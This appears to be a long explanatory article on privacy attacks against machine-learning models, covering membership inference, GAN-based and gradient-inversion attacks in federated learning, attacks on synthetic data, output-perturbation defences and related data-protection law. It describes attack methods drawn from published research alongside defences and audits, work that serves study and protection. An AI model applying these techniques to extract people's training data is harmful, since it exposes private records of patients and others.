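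The opinion also covers personal data that are inaccurate because someone inferred them statistically. A poor portrait may therefore still have legal consequences, especially if the attacker knows which named person it is meant to show. Gemini's lower success rates may reduce the practical danger more than they reduce a developer's legal duties.

A classifier with one class per employee seems hard to call anonymous under the opinion, even if nobody attacks it. Authorities should check that a model's outputs do not relate to the people whose data trained it, but the purpose of this classifier is to name those people. The opinion does not discuss this case, but it says that a model designed to provide personal data from its training cannot be anonymous, and gives the similar example of a model tuned to mimic a particular person's voice.

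Slides from the secretariat of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025) list the attacks that a supposedly anonymous model should withstand, including model inversion, membership inference, reconstruction and attribute inference (guessing a sensitive fact about a person from other known facts).

NIST's taxonomy sets no legal test, but it lists some attacks that happened outside research. Its examples of poisoning attacks, which corrupt the data a model learns from, include users' corruption of Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016 and mass mailings meant to retrain Gmail's spam filter. Its section on privacy attacks lists no comparable incident of model inversion or membership inference. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because the taxonomy is not a register of incidents, and an attacker who has a model's weights can run the whole attack on their own computer, where the developer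 cannot see it.

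## How can a GAN tell whether a record was in the training set?

Model inversion attacks use GANs mainly to produce realistic faces. Membership inference attackers do not need this because they already have the record they are testing, such as a photograph or hospital file. They have found other uses for GANs, though simpler methods now compete with most of these.

### The membership game

Researchers define the attack as a game between a challenger and an attacker. In the version that *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses, the challenger draws a training set from a population, trains the target model on it and lets the attacker query the model. The challenger then mixes some of the training records (members) with fresh records from the same population (non-members) and gives the attacker the mixture. The attacker marks the records they believe are members.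 This attacker has access to the model only after training. In federated learning, where several parties train one model together, a participant can also attack during training.

Two rates describe the result. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attacker marks, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that the attacker marks by mistake. The attacker's advantage is the difference:

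$$\text{Adv} = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

Random guessing has an advantage of zero, however many records the attacker marks. If half the records in the mixture are members, the accuracy is $(1 + \text{Adv})/2$, so an advantage of 10 points means 55% accuracy.

Two attacks with the same advantage can pose very different threats. Suppose an attacker has the files of 100,000 patients, and a hospital trained its model on 1,000 of them.

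| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 55% | 10% |
| FPR | 45% | 0.1% |
| Advantage | 10 points | 9.9 points |
| Members marked, out of 1,000 | 550 | 100 |
| Non-members marked, out of 99,000 | 44,550 | 99 |
| Chance that a marked patient is a member | 1.2% | 50% |

An attacker learns almost nothing about any one patient from Attack A, because members make up only 1% of the files. Attack B misses nine members in ten, but half of the patients it marks are in the training set.

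Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, argued that researchers should report an attack's true-positive rate (TPR) at a false-positive rate (FPR) of 0.1% or less, because average accuracy does not show whether the attack can identify anyone with confidence. Most earlier attacks did poorly by this measure. Differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee, limits how far the TPR of any attack can rise above its FPR.

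Many studies of generative models instead report the AUC, the area under the curve of TPR against FPR. It equals the chance that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. Like accuracy, the AUC is an average, and most of the curve lies at FPRs that would give an attacker too many false alarms.

### Why members stand out

Members of the training set tend to have a lower loss than new records, so the simplest attack, studied by Yeom and colleagues, marks every record whose loss is below a fixed threshold as a member. If the target gives the correct label a score of 99% on a typical member and 90% on a typical non-member, the losses are 0.01 and 0.11, and a threshold of 0.05 separates them. According to *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019), this attack is nearly as accurate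 as a neural network trained for the task.

Shokri and colleagues train that neural network using shadow models. The attacker trains several of these to imitate the target model, on data similar to the private data. The attacker knows which records each shadow model learned from, and so can label its scores on those records "in" and its scores on other records "out". A separate attack model for each class then learns to tell the two kinds of score list apart. To test a record, the attacker gives the target model's scores for it to the attack model for its class.

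The survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021) says that more shadow models can make the attack more accurate, because they supply more labelled examples. *ML-Leaks* (2018) used a single shadow model, which greatly reduced the computation required, and also removed the need to know the target's architecture.

None of these attacks accounts for differences between records. A sharp, typical photograph of a cat gets a high score from almost any cat classifier, whether or not it trained on the photograph, but a blurred photograph of a cat in a hat may get a high score only from a model that trained on it. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) notes that the early attacks used one threshold for every record, and setting a threshold for each record greatly improves them.

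### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues' likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, does this by working out how models behave on each record with and without it in their training data. The attacker trains many shadow models, half of them on data that include the record and half on data that leave it out. Each shadow model gives the record's correct label a score $p$, which the attacker converts to

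$$\phi(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The conversion spreads out scores close to 100%, so that 99% becomes 4.6 and 99.99% becomes 9.2. The converted scores also follow a roughly normal distribution, which means that the attacker can summarise each group by a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The attacker then converts the target model's own score in the same way and computes

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\phi;\, \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(\phi;\, \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)},$$

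where $\mathcal{N}$ is the height of the normal curve at $\phi$. A large ratio means that the target's score is much more typical of models that trained on the record.

Suppose that $\phi$ for the blurred cat averages 4 when the photograph is in the training data and 0 when it isn't, with a standard deviation of 1 in each case. If the target gives the photograph a score of 95%, $\phi$ is about 3 and the ratio is about 55, which is strong evidence of membership. For the typical cat, suppose the averages are 5.5 and 5, with the same standard deviation. A score of 99.6% makes $\phi$ about 5.5 and the ratio only 1.1. A single threshold between the two scores would have marked the typical cat as a member and missed the blurred one.

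At low FPRs, LiRA was ten times as powerful as earlier attacks, and it also did better on the older average measures. However, it requires a lot of information and computation. According to *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks* (2024), the shadow models have the same architecture and training algorithm as the target, and the attacker needs data from the same population as the target's training data. The attack works best with 256 shadow models. Du and colleagues report that one run on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs of objects and animals, takes about six days on a modern graphics processor.

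An attacker who has to train the shadow models before learning which records to test cannot include those records in the training data. The attacker then has only the "out" scores and has to judge whether the target's score would be unusually high for a non-member.

A developer can get a rough idea of the risk from the target model's losses alone. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA's success is closely related to the ratio of the model's test loss to its training loss.

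### What a GAN can add against a classifier

Shadow models need training data, and an attacker may not have enough. Shokri and colleagues made some of their training data by searching for inputs that the target classified with high confidence. For photographs, such a search usually produces noise, as the early inversion attacks showed. A GAN trained on a modest set of public images can generate realistic training images instead.

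The attacker can also train the GAN on the target model's outputs, much as LOKT does for model inversion, so that the generator makes images for which those outputs are as confident as they are for members. GANMIA (2021) is one black-box attack that uses a GAN against classifiers.

A GAN can give the shadow models more images, but these add little new information about the population because the generator recombines what its own training images contain. If the generated images are also less varied than real ones, the shadow models may overfit more or less than the target does, and the attacker will then misjudge how confident the target should be about a member.

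A more basic problem with imitation is that the target never trained on the generated images, so its scores for them show how it treats non-members. A high score means that an image is typical of its class, which helps with model inversion but is not evidence of membership. Du and colleagues similarly object that copies trained on the target's outputs reproduce its behaviour only on non-members, so the attacker still does not know how membership changes a score.

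The imitative attack does not use a GAN. The attacker takes real data from the same population and trains a few models to match the target's scores on them, with extra weight on the correct label and the most likely wrong one. These imitators approximate how the target scores non-members, the records outside its training set. The attacker then continues to train each imitator on a chosen set of "pivot" records, using their true labels, and records how their scores change. To test a new record, the attacker finds similar pivot records and uses their scores after this training to estimate how the target would score the new record if it were a member.

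On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the imitative attack had more than nine times the true-positive rate of the best earlier attack that trains its models in advance, at a false-positive rate of 0.001% and with 5% of the computing power. The imitators do better because they copy the specific target, whereas ordinary shadow models show only how models of that type behave on average. A GAN might still help an attacker who has very little real data, but it cannot supply the examples of changed behaviour that the pivot records provide.

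### Ranking records with a discriminator

A GAN is more useful to the attacker when the target is also a generative model, such as a GAN that a hospital trained on patients' scans and uses to produce synthetic ones. Such a model does not return a score for a given record, so the attacker cannot check its confidence. *LOGAN* (Hayes, Melis and colleagues, 2017) presented the first membership inference attack on generative models. It gives the example of a face generator trained on a database of criminals, where learning that someone's face was in the training set would reveal that they have a criminal record.

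An attacker with full access to the target GAN can use its discriminator directly. An overfitted discriminator gives training images higher scores than other real images, so the attacker scores every candidate record, sorts the records by score and labels the top $n$ as members, where $n$ is the size of the training set.

Developers normally discard the discriminator after training, since only the generator is needed to make images. An attacker who can only collect samples from the target model can train a new GAN with those samples as its real data. If the target has overfitted, its samples lie close to its training records. The new discriminator learns to score images like those samples highly, so it tends to rank members of the training set above similar non-members. This attack can be used on any generative model because it needs only the model's output.

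Hayes and colleagues tested the attacks on photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, on CIFAR-10 and on retina scans of people with diabetic eye disease. The table gives their best results, measured as the share of the top $n$ records that were in the training set.

| Attack | Faces | CIFAR-10 | Retina scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's own discriminator | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Attacker's GAN, trained on samples only | 40% | 37% | 22% |
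| Attacker's GAN, with 30% of members and non-members already known | 60% | 58% | 81% |
| Guessing | 10% | 10% | 20% |

With samples alone, the attack did four times as well as guessing on faces but hardly better than guessing on the retina scans, where membership is most sensitive. It became strong on the scans only when the attacker already knew whether nearly a third of the records were in the training set. Hayes and colleagues suggest that this knowledge could come from social networks or leaked datasets.

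The 40% for faces also looks weaker when expressed as TPR and FPR. The training set had 1,323 photographs, and there were 11,910 others. The attacker names 1,323 photographs, of which about 529 are members and 794 are not, so the TPR is 40% and the FPR is 6.7%. At an FPR of 0.1%, the attacker could wrongly name only about 12 non-members. The attacker's guesses were more reliable for the highest-ranked records, but Hayes and colleagues did not measure the TPR at such a low FPR.

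Simpler attacks failed in the same experiments. Ranking the real photographs by their average pixel distance from generated ones did no better than guessing, and an attack based on a shadow GAN reached about 18% on faces. The successful attack on generated samples needed 1.6 million of them and took 42 minutes on one graphics processor. Hayes and colleagues estimated the cost at about $2,350, assuming the price of a commercial image service.

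How much a discriminator reveals depends on the target. One GAN design, BEGAN, made good images but revealed much less, and the attack on it scored 19% on CIFAR-10, against 10% for guessing. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Membership Inference on Generative Music* (Chow, Samiullah and colleagues, December 2025) tested the attack on MuseGAN, which composes music for several instruments. The discriminator picked out members 50.4% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Chow and colleagues then trained a second model ten times as long on a fifth of the data, to make it overfit, but the attack still succeeded only 11% of the time, against 10% for guessing. A leaked discriminator is therefore a serious risk for some GANs and negligible for others, and a developer can find out which by running this attack before release.

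### Measuring how closely a generator can copy a record

An attacker with only the generator can use it more directly. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *GAN-Leaks*, reasoned that a generator should be able to reproduce its training records more closely than other records. The attacker looks for the generated image nearest to the candidate $x$ and measures the distance $L$ between them:

$$d(x) = \min_z L\big(x, G(z)\big)$$

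A small distance between a record and the generator's closest match suggests that the record was in the training set. The attacker searches the latent space as in model inversion, but already has the photograph and wants to know how well the generator can match it. For faces, the distance $L$ combines differences in pixels and in neural-network features, plus a small penalty for unusual latent vectors.

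How the attacker searches for the generated sample closest to a record depends on their access to the GAN. An attacker who can only see samples collects 20,000 of them and takes the one nearest the record. An attacker who can choose the latent vectors can find closer matches by trial and error. An attacker who has the generator's weights can use gradients to guide the search.

Some pictures are easy for any generator to reproduce. A plain face against a blank wall gives a small distance even if the target never saw it, while a face half hidden by a patterned scarf gives a large one even if it was in the training set. The attacker corrects for this with a second generator $G_r$, trained on other data of the same kind:

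$$d_{\text{cal}}(x) = \min_z L\big(x, G(z)\big) - \min_z L\big(x, G_r(z)\big)$$

Suppose the target and reference generators both have a distance of 0.10 from the plain face, but the target's distance from the face with the scarf is 0.30 and the reference's is 0.40. The target's raw distances suggest that the plain face is the member, because its distance is smaller. Subtracting the reference's distances gives 0 for the plain face and −0.10 for the face with the scarf, which suggests that the face with the scarf is the member. LiRA makes the same kind of correction when it compares a record's score with the scores expected from models that never saw the record.

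The table shows the AUC of the corrected attack on four GANs trained on 20,000 CelebA photographs. The last row is for the attack by Hayes and colleagues, using the target's own discriminator.

| What the attacker has | PGGAN | WGAN-GP | DCGAN | VAEGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Choice of latent vector | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Generator's weights | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
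| Discriminator | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.61 |

With only generated samples, the attack barely beat guessing. Access to the weights helped most against VAEGAN, a GAN whose training explicitly rewards the generator for reproducing its training images. On the other three GANs, the discriminator revealed far more than the generator, so developers have good reason to delete the discriminator.

Even these figures come from a fairly easy setting, because the training sets contained every photograph of the chosen people. When Chen and colleagues instead chose photographs at random, so that one person's photographs could be split between the training set and the rest, the uncorrected attack's score on PGGAN's weights fell from 0.59 to 0.54.

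Leakage depends heavily on the size of the training set. These are the AUCs of the uncorrected attack on PGGAN:

| Training photographs | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Generator's weights | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.55 |

A generator trained on only 512 photographs can nearly memorise them, while one trained on 20,000 has to learn what faces have in common. Attacks on medical records also became less accurate as the training set grew. Using samples from a WGAN-GP trained on intensive-care patients, the corrected attack had an AUC of 0.89 for 1,024 patients and 0.56 for 8,192. An attack using the discriminator still had an AUC of 0.98 for 8,192 patients, so more data protected patients only if the discriminator stayed private.

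Zhumagambetov, Giesa and colleagues (2026), in *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data*, audited four models, including one GAN, that generate intensive-care measurements such as heart rate and blood pressure over time. Established attacks on the synthetic data were ineffective when the training set was large enough. The main training set had about 21,000 hospital stays. Small datasets, which are common for rare diseases, remain the greater worry.

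### Attacks on synthetic data without a GAN

Organisations often release a synthetic dataset but keep the generator private. An attacker who also has public data from the same population can compare the two datasets in several ways. DOMIAS estimates how common records like the candidate are in each set and divides one estimate by the other. *Black-Box Training Data Identification in GANs via Detector Networks* (2023) trains a single network to tell a GAN's samples from public data. A simpler method, the Data Plagiarism Index (DPI), finds the candidate's nearest neighbours in the two sets combined and counts how many are synthetic. If 14 of the 20 nearest are synthetic, the generator has produced suspiciously many records near the candidate.

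Ward, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models*, compared eight such attacks on tabular data from nine generators and 57 datasets. They included a version of the LOGAN attack in which a GAN's discriminator learns to distinguish synthetic records from public ones. They also tested an ordinary classifier, such as a random forest, on the same task.

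At a false positive rate of 1%, the discriminator had the worst average rank of all the attacks and came first in about 1% of the tests, compared with 9% for the ordinary classifier and 14% for DPI. On AUC, the discriminator was second to last. This is probably because the classifier trains directly on the distinction the attacker needs, whereas a discriminator also trains against a generator whose output keeps changing.

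No attack performed best in every test, and Ward and colleagues found that combining the attacks' scores gave better average ranks than any single attack. The discriminator may therefore still be worth including in a combination. The tests used only tabular data, so the discriminator's low rank is weaker evidence about photographs, where meaningful distances and neighbour counts are harder to define.

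The strongest attacks on synthetic data use shadow models. The attacker builds many training sets, puts the target record into half of them, trains the generator on each, and teaches a classifier to tell from the synthetic output whether the record was in the training set. According to *ReMIA* (Scassola, Coser and Saccani, 2026), this takes hundreds of training runs for each target record. One earlier study needed 75,000 records to evaluate the attack on training sets of 1,000.

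ReMIA is a test that developers can use to check a generator with less computation. The developer picks two separate groups of records, adds the same extra records to each, and trains the generator separately on each combined set. A neural network then learns to tell the two resulting synthetic datasets apart, and training continues until it has almost memorised them. The developer then gives the network the real records from the two groups and checks whether it can tell which group each came from. If it can, the synthetic data contain information about individual records. The network's AUC on this task is the privacy score.

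Scassola and colleagues found ReMIA about as sensitive as the best attacks, although it needs only two training runs and at most as much extra data as one training set. Like the LOGAN attack, it trains a network on generated records and then applies it to real ones, but it needs neither a second generator nor public data. An outside attacker could not run it, because it requires retraining the generator on chosen groups of records. Its score is an average over the records tested, and shadow-model attacks succeed considerably more often against outliers. A developer whose generator scores well should therefore still test the most unusual records separately.

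## What can an attacker do by taking part in the training?

An attacker who helps to train a model can watch it change from round to round, which reveals more than the finished weights do. Federated learning puts many parties in this position. Suppose ten hospitals want to train a classifier together without pooling their patients' scans. A central server sends all of them the current model. Each hospital trains it for a while on its own scans and sends back only the change in the weights, called an update. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the model:

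$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \frac{u_1 + u_2 + \cdots + u_n}{n}$$

Here $\theta_{\text{old}}$ and $\theta_{\text{new}}$ are the shared model's weights before and after the round, and $u_1$ to $u_n$ are the updates from the $n$ participants. The scans never leave the hospitals, but every update depends on them. Each participant receives the new shared model in every round, and the server also receives the individual updates.

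### A participant with a GAN

Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz (2017), in *Deep Models Under the GAN*, showed how an ordinary participant can attack the others. They used an early form of federated learning in which participants take turns training the model and uploading their changes, with no averaging. All participants agree on a list of classes and declare which ones they hold. Suppose the victim holds handwritten 3s, and the attacker, who has none, wants to know what they look like.

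1. The attacker trains honestly with the others until the shared model is fairly accurate.
2. The attacker downloads the latest model and makes a private copy, which serves as the discriminator of a GAN.
3. The attacker trains a generator until the copy classifies its images as 3s.
4. The attacker labels these images as a different class, one that contains nothing real, then trains the model on them and uploads the changes as usual.
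5. The victim downloads a model that now confuses real 3s with the fake class. Training on real 3s corrects this by strengthening the features that separate them from the attacker's imitations.
6. The attacker downloads the improved model, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

The victim thus does the discriminator's usual job of telling real images from generated ones, using data that the attacker never sees. The attack also works without the false label, but the generated digits were much clearer with it. The generator began to produce good images once the shared model was about 80% accurate.

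In a test on photographs of 40 people, each of 40 honest participants held photographs of a different person. The attacker had no data but reconstructed a victim's face. Hitaj and colleagues show sample images but report no attack accuracy from a separate evaluator, so it is hard to say how often the attack succeeds. Like model inversion, the attack recovers only a likeness of a class. That likeness exposed the victim because nobody else in the experiment held photographs of that person.

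One possible countermeasure is secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the updates but not the individual ones. In a common design, each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to their update and the other subtracts. If two updates are 3 and 5 and the secret number is 57, the server receives 60 and −52, which still add up to 8. Secure aggregation does not stop Hitaj and colleagues' attack, because the attacker needs only the shared model that every participant receives.

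Noise can help, depending on what it hides. Record-level differential privacy hides the influence of any single training record, but it may not hide a face that appears in ten photographs. Hitaj and colleagues found that the attack still worked with a privacy budget of 10 or 100 per parameter. With a budget of 0.01 the attack failed, but the shared model also failed to learn. Budgets of 10 and 100 guarantee very little privacy, so the experiment provides little evidence about strong record-level protection.

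Participant-level noise hides a participant's whole contribution. The server typically limits the size of each update and adds random noise to the average. Hitaj and colleagues expected this to stop their attack, though they did not know how to build a practical system with it. The noise suits models whose classes many participants share. If only one participant has photographs of a person, the model cannot learn to recognise that person, because the noise hides that participant's contribution.

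### A server that singles out one participant

Averaging weakens the false-label trick, because with 20 participants the attacker's update makes up a twentieth of the change to the shared model. Wang, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Inferring Class Representatives*, ran Hitaj and colleagues' attack under these conditions on the same collection of faces. It produced no recognisable faces, and it made the shared model's accuracy fall and fluctuate sharply.

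Wang and colleagues put the attacker at the server instead. In each round, their attack, mGAN-AI, builds a discriminator from the shared model plus the victim's update, which biases it towards the victim's data. The discriminator has three outputs, which predict whether an image is real, which class it belongs to and whether it came from the victim. For real images, the server can use the test set it keeps for checking the shared model.

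The server has no examples of the participants' own data, so it estimates some. It starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until training the shared model on the resulting images would produce the update that a participant sent. These images are rough, but the server can use them to train the discriminator to tell the victim's data from other people's. The generator then learns to make images that the discriminator attributes to the victim.

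A server that breaks the training protocol can send the victim a separate copy of the model that nobody else trains, so all changes to that copy come from the victim's data.

In a test with ten participants, Wang and colleagues rotated the victim's handwritten digits, and the reconstructed digits were rotated too. In another, the victim's photographs showed people wearing glasses, while other participants had photographs of some of the same people without them. The reconstructed images showed glasses too. The attack can therefore recover features specific to one participant's data, at least when they are this obvious.

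Wang and colleagues also compared the attacks by inception score, which rises when a standard image classifier labels each picture with confidence and the labels vary across the set. The ordinary version scored 1.42, the separate-copy version 1.61, and Hitaj and colleagues' attack 1.18. Real photographs scored 1.55, less than the separate-copy version, so the score is a poor guide to how closely a picture resembles the victim.

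Secure aggregation blocks the ordinary version of the attack, because the server never sees the victim's update. Wang and colleagues object that it also stops the server spotting harmful updates from malicious participants.

### Membership inference by a participant

The server is also better placed than a participant for membership inference. According to *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (2018), the server can collect every participant's updates in each epoch and attack each participant separately, while a participant sees only the combined result, in which averaging dilutes everyone's influence. A participant may also lack data to train an attack model, since the others often hold data from different classes.

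Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Model-Level Membership Privacy Leakage*, used a GAN to infer which participant a record belongs to. The attacker copies the shared model into the discriminator after every round, generates images of all the classes and trains a classifier on them. The method assumes that no two participants hold the same class. If the classifier labels a record as a 7, and the victim has declared that they hold the 7s, the attacker attributes the record to the victim.

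The attack checks only the class of a record, so it does not establish membership in the usual sense. A handwritten 7 that nobody used in training would get the same answer as one from the training data. If the attacker already knows that a record was in the training data, the method can show whose it was.

Other studies used GANs similarly. *GAN Enhanced Membership Inference* (2020) reported 98% accuracy for a participant who adds generated data to the attack's training set. *Subject-Level Membership Inference Attack via Data Augmentation* reported an AUC 12.6% to 16.8% higher than the classical attack's. However, generated images have no labels, and *ALGANs* points out that the target model may mislabel them when its scores are ambiguous.

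*FedMIA* (2025) combines the updates of all participants from all rounds. It outperformed other membership inference attacks and remained effective against six defences. An attacker needs the individual updates, which secure aggregation would hide.

### Recovering a particular photograph

The attacks described so far produce images that are typical of a class or a participant. Gradient inversion tries to recover the actual training images that produced an update. If a participant takes a single training step, the update is the gradient $g$ of the training loss, multiplied by a known step size. The attacker, usually the server, guesses an image, computes the gradient it would have produced, and adjusts the guess until that gradient matches $g$.

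With a GAN, the attacker searches for a latent vector instead of pixels:

$$\min_z \; d\big(\nabla_\theta L(G(z), y),\; g\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is again the shared model's weights, $L$ is its training loss and $d$ measures the mismatch between the gradients, often using the angle between them. For one image, the attacker can read the label $y$ from the gradient. In the last layer, the gradient for each class's weights is the image's features multiplied by $p_k - 1$ for the true class and by $p_k$ for every other class, where $p_k$ is the model's predicted probability for class $k$. The true class is therefore the only one whose gradient points in the opposite direction from the others.

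*GIFD* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) first searches for the best latent vector and then adjusts the features inside the generator, layer by layer. IF-GMI later did the same against fully trained classifiers. At each layer the search must stay close to its starting point to keep the picture realistic. The attacker chooses the image whose gradient matches best.

Fang and colleagues tested this on images 64 pixels square, with one training step on an untrained ResNet-18. The table compares GIFD with two earlier attacks on ImageNet photographs at different batch sizes (the number of images per update). The figures are peak signal-to-noise ratios in decibels, and a higher ratio means a closer reconstruction. The typical pixel error is 10% of the brightness range at 20 decibels and 20% at 14.

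| Attack | 1 image | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel search, no GAN | 17.5 | 15.2 | 14.4 | 13.7 | 13.2 | 12.1 |
| GAN, latent vector only | 12.8 | 12.9 | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.8 | 11.1 |
| GIFD | 20.6 | 16.8 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 14.7 | 13.8 |

GIFD did best at every batch size, but its score fell by almost four decibels when the batch grew from one image to two. The latent-only attack did worse than the pixel search at every size. A generator's latent vectors cover a limited range of pictures, and a diverse collection like ImageNet contains many that the generator cannot match closely.

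On single face photographs, GIFD reached 21.3 decibels without a defence. Clipping the gradient to a maximum length made no difference, probably because the attack compares gradient directions. Deleting 90% of the gradient's entries reduced the figure to 17.3, and adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 reduced it to 13.7. Under that noise, the latent-only attack scored slightly higher than GIFD because it still drew well-formed faces, though they were quite different from the originals.

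### How much comes from the gradient?

A generator can produce a convincing picture even when the attack extracts little information from the update. In *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the latent-only attack random noise in place of the real gradient. As long as it had the right label, the attack still produced images of the right kind of object. Most of the picture came from the generator and the label, so a realistic result is weak evidence of a leak. GIFD used the same kind of generator but matched single images much more closely, which suggests that its wider search does extract details from the gradient.

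Tests of the pixel search also favoured the attacker. Guo and colleagues found that it works better on untrained networks than on trained ones, and gets worse with larger images, larger batches and deeper networks. In practice, participants usually train for many steps before sending an update, so the server sees only the total change. From that total, even an attacker who knew the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs recovered the images poorly. Huang, Gupta and colleagues had already warned in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021) that some attacks weaken substantially without the strong assumptions they rely on.

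Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested gradient inversion without a GAN on modern networks. They gave the attacker the correct label and updates computed from one image in a single training step. With photographs 224 pixels square, the attack recovered some coarse structure from one network, Swin-T, and at most faint colours from four others. With two images per update, it failed on Swin-T too.

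They also used small images to measure how much a good prior could help. Instead of a generator, they gave the attacker the private image itself with noise mixed in, which is better information than any GAN could supply. The search reached an accurate picture from any starting point on two leaky networks, but on three resistant ones the result was only as good as the starting point. A GAN attack on a resistant network would probably return a plausible picture that contains little information from the victim's data.

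Valadi and colleagues used one private image per setting and say that their conclusions do not cover attacks with learned priors. GradViT, an earlier attack of that kind, reconstructed images of the same size from vision transformers. Valadi and colleagues also warn that small networks trained on low-resolution images, which are common in medical imaging, resemble the ones that leaked. Tests on photographs also do not settle the risk for text. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that researchers have extended gradient inversion to text.

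This uncertainty has affected at least one real project. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The national privacy authority concluded that gradient inversion might expose sensitive information in the shared weights, and the project ended without an extension. The model used tables of patient data, so the experiments on images cannot show whether the authority was right.

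### When the server changes the model

A dishonest server can make gradients much easier to invert. Suppose each neuron in a network's first layer computes a weighted sum of the pixels and adds a number called the bias. For one image $x$, the gradient for the neuron's weights is $\delta x$ and the gradient for its bias is $\delta$, where $\delta$ measures how strongly the neuron affects the loss. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives $x$ exactly, without a search or a GAN. If several images activate the neuron, the division gives a blend of them.

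The Robbing the Fed attack separates the images by inserting a layer in which each neuron responds only to images brighter than its own cutoff. Subtracting the gradients of neighbouring neurons leaves only the images whose brightness falls between the two cutoffs, often just one image. With 1,000 such neurons, Guo and colleagues recovered 60 or 61 of the 64 images in a batch.

Secure aggregation does not always prevent this. The server can send different models to different participants, chosen so that everyone except the victim returns a zero gradient for certain weights. The sum for those weights is then the victim's own gradient.

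Participants can look for such tampering. *Hear No Evil* (2025) checks the model's parameters for statistical oddities before local training begins. *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) also looks for improbable patterns in the weights, and for unusual loss and gradient behaviour during training. Both report that their checks are lightweight and catch the known attacks they tested. A hospital can run them on its own computers, but a phone user depends on an app that often comes from the company running the server.

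Noise has the same weakness if the server adds it, since a dishonest server can read the updates first or leave the noise out. To protect themselves from the server, participants have to add noise before sending their updates. With secure aggregation, each participant can add less noise, because the server sees only the sum, which contains everyone's noise.

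## Does altering or withholding outputs stop the leakage?

A company that keeps its model on its own servers controls what each user sees, so it can alter the outputs without changing the model. This approach, called output perturbation, avoids retraining. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defending Against Neural Network Model Inversion Attacks via Data Poisoning* that most defences against inversion require retraining the classifier, which is impractical for large models already in use.

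### Returning less

Suppose a door-entry classifier knows five employees. The table shows its scores for one photograph and three ways to reveal less of them.

| What the service returns | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Eva |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scores | 72.4% | 14.8% | 8.3% | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| Scores rounded to one decimal place | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Top two scores | 72.4% | 14.8% | – | – | – |
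| Label only | "Ana" | – | – | – | – |

Rounding the scores hampers an inversion attack that uses them to guide its search. Suppose an attacker is trying to reconstruct Eva's face, and a change to the generated face raises her score from 1% to 4%. If the service rounds to one decimal place, it returns 0.0 both times, so the attacker cannot tell that the change helped. Returning only the top two scores hides Eva's score until she is one of the two.

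Attackers can adapt to altered or withheld outputs. The 2019 attack trains a network to turn scores back into photographs. According to Fang and colleagues, it kept only the top few scores for each public photograph during training, so the network learned to work from incomplete lists. LOKT needs no scores, though it makes millions of queries.

Rounding does even less against membership inference. In *MemGuard*, Jia, Salem and colleagues (2019) trained an attack on scores rounded to one decimal place, as an attacker would if the provider rounded them. It was 72.9% accurate on records of places people had visited, compared with 73.0% using the full scores. Rounded scores also worked as well as full ones on Texas hospital records and images of tissue samples. Showing only the top scores is no better. In *Defending Model Inversion and Membership Inference Attacks via Prediction Purification*,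 Yang, Shao and colleagues (2020) cite earlier experiments in which the highest score alone, or the top three, was enough for an effective attack.

Returning only the label removes all the confidence scores, but legitimate users lose them too. A door system could use the score to ask for a badge when its confidence is only 72%, and a doctor would want to know whether a diagnosis scored 51% or 99%.

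### Noise that fools the attacker's classifier

Many membership attacks feed a model's scores to a neural network. MemGuard, the defence that Jia and colleagues propose, still returns scores but turns them into an adversarial example that fools this network. The provider doesn't have the attacker's network, so it trains its own, $g$, and relies on changes that fool $g$ also fooling the attacker's network.

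Let $s$ be the list of scores, $n$ the noise and $g(s)$ the estimated probability that the record is a member. MemGuard chooses the noise at random in a way that minimises

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[g(s+n)] - 0.5\,\big|$$

subject to

$$\arg\max_j\,(s_j+n_j) = \arg\max_j\, s_j, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\|n\|_1 \le b, \qquad s_j+n_j \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j (s_j+n_j) = 1.$$

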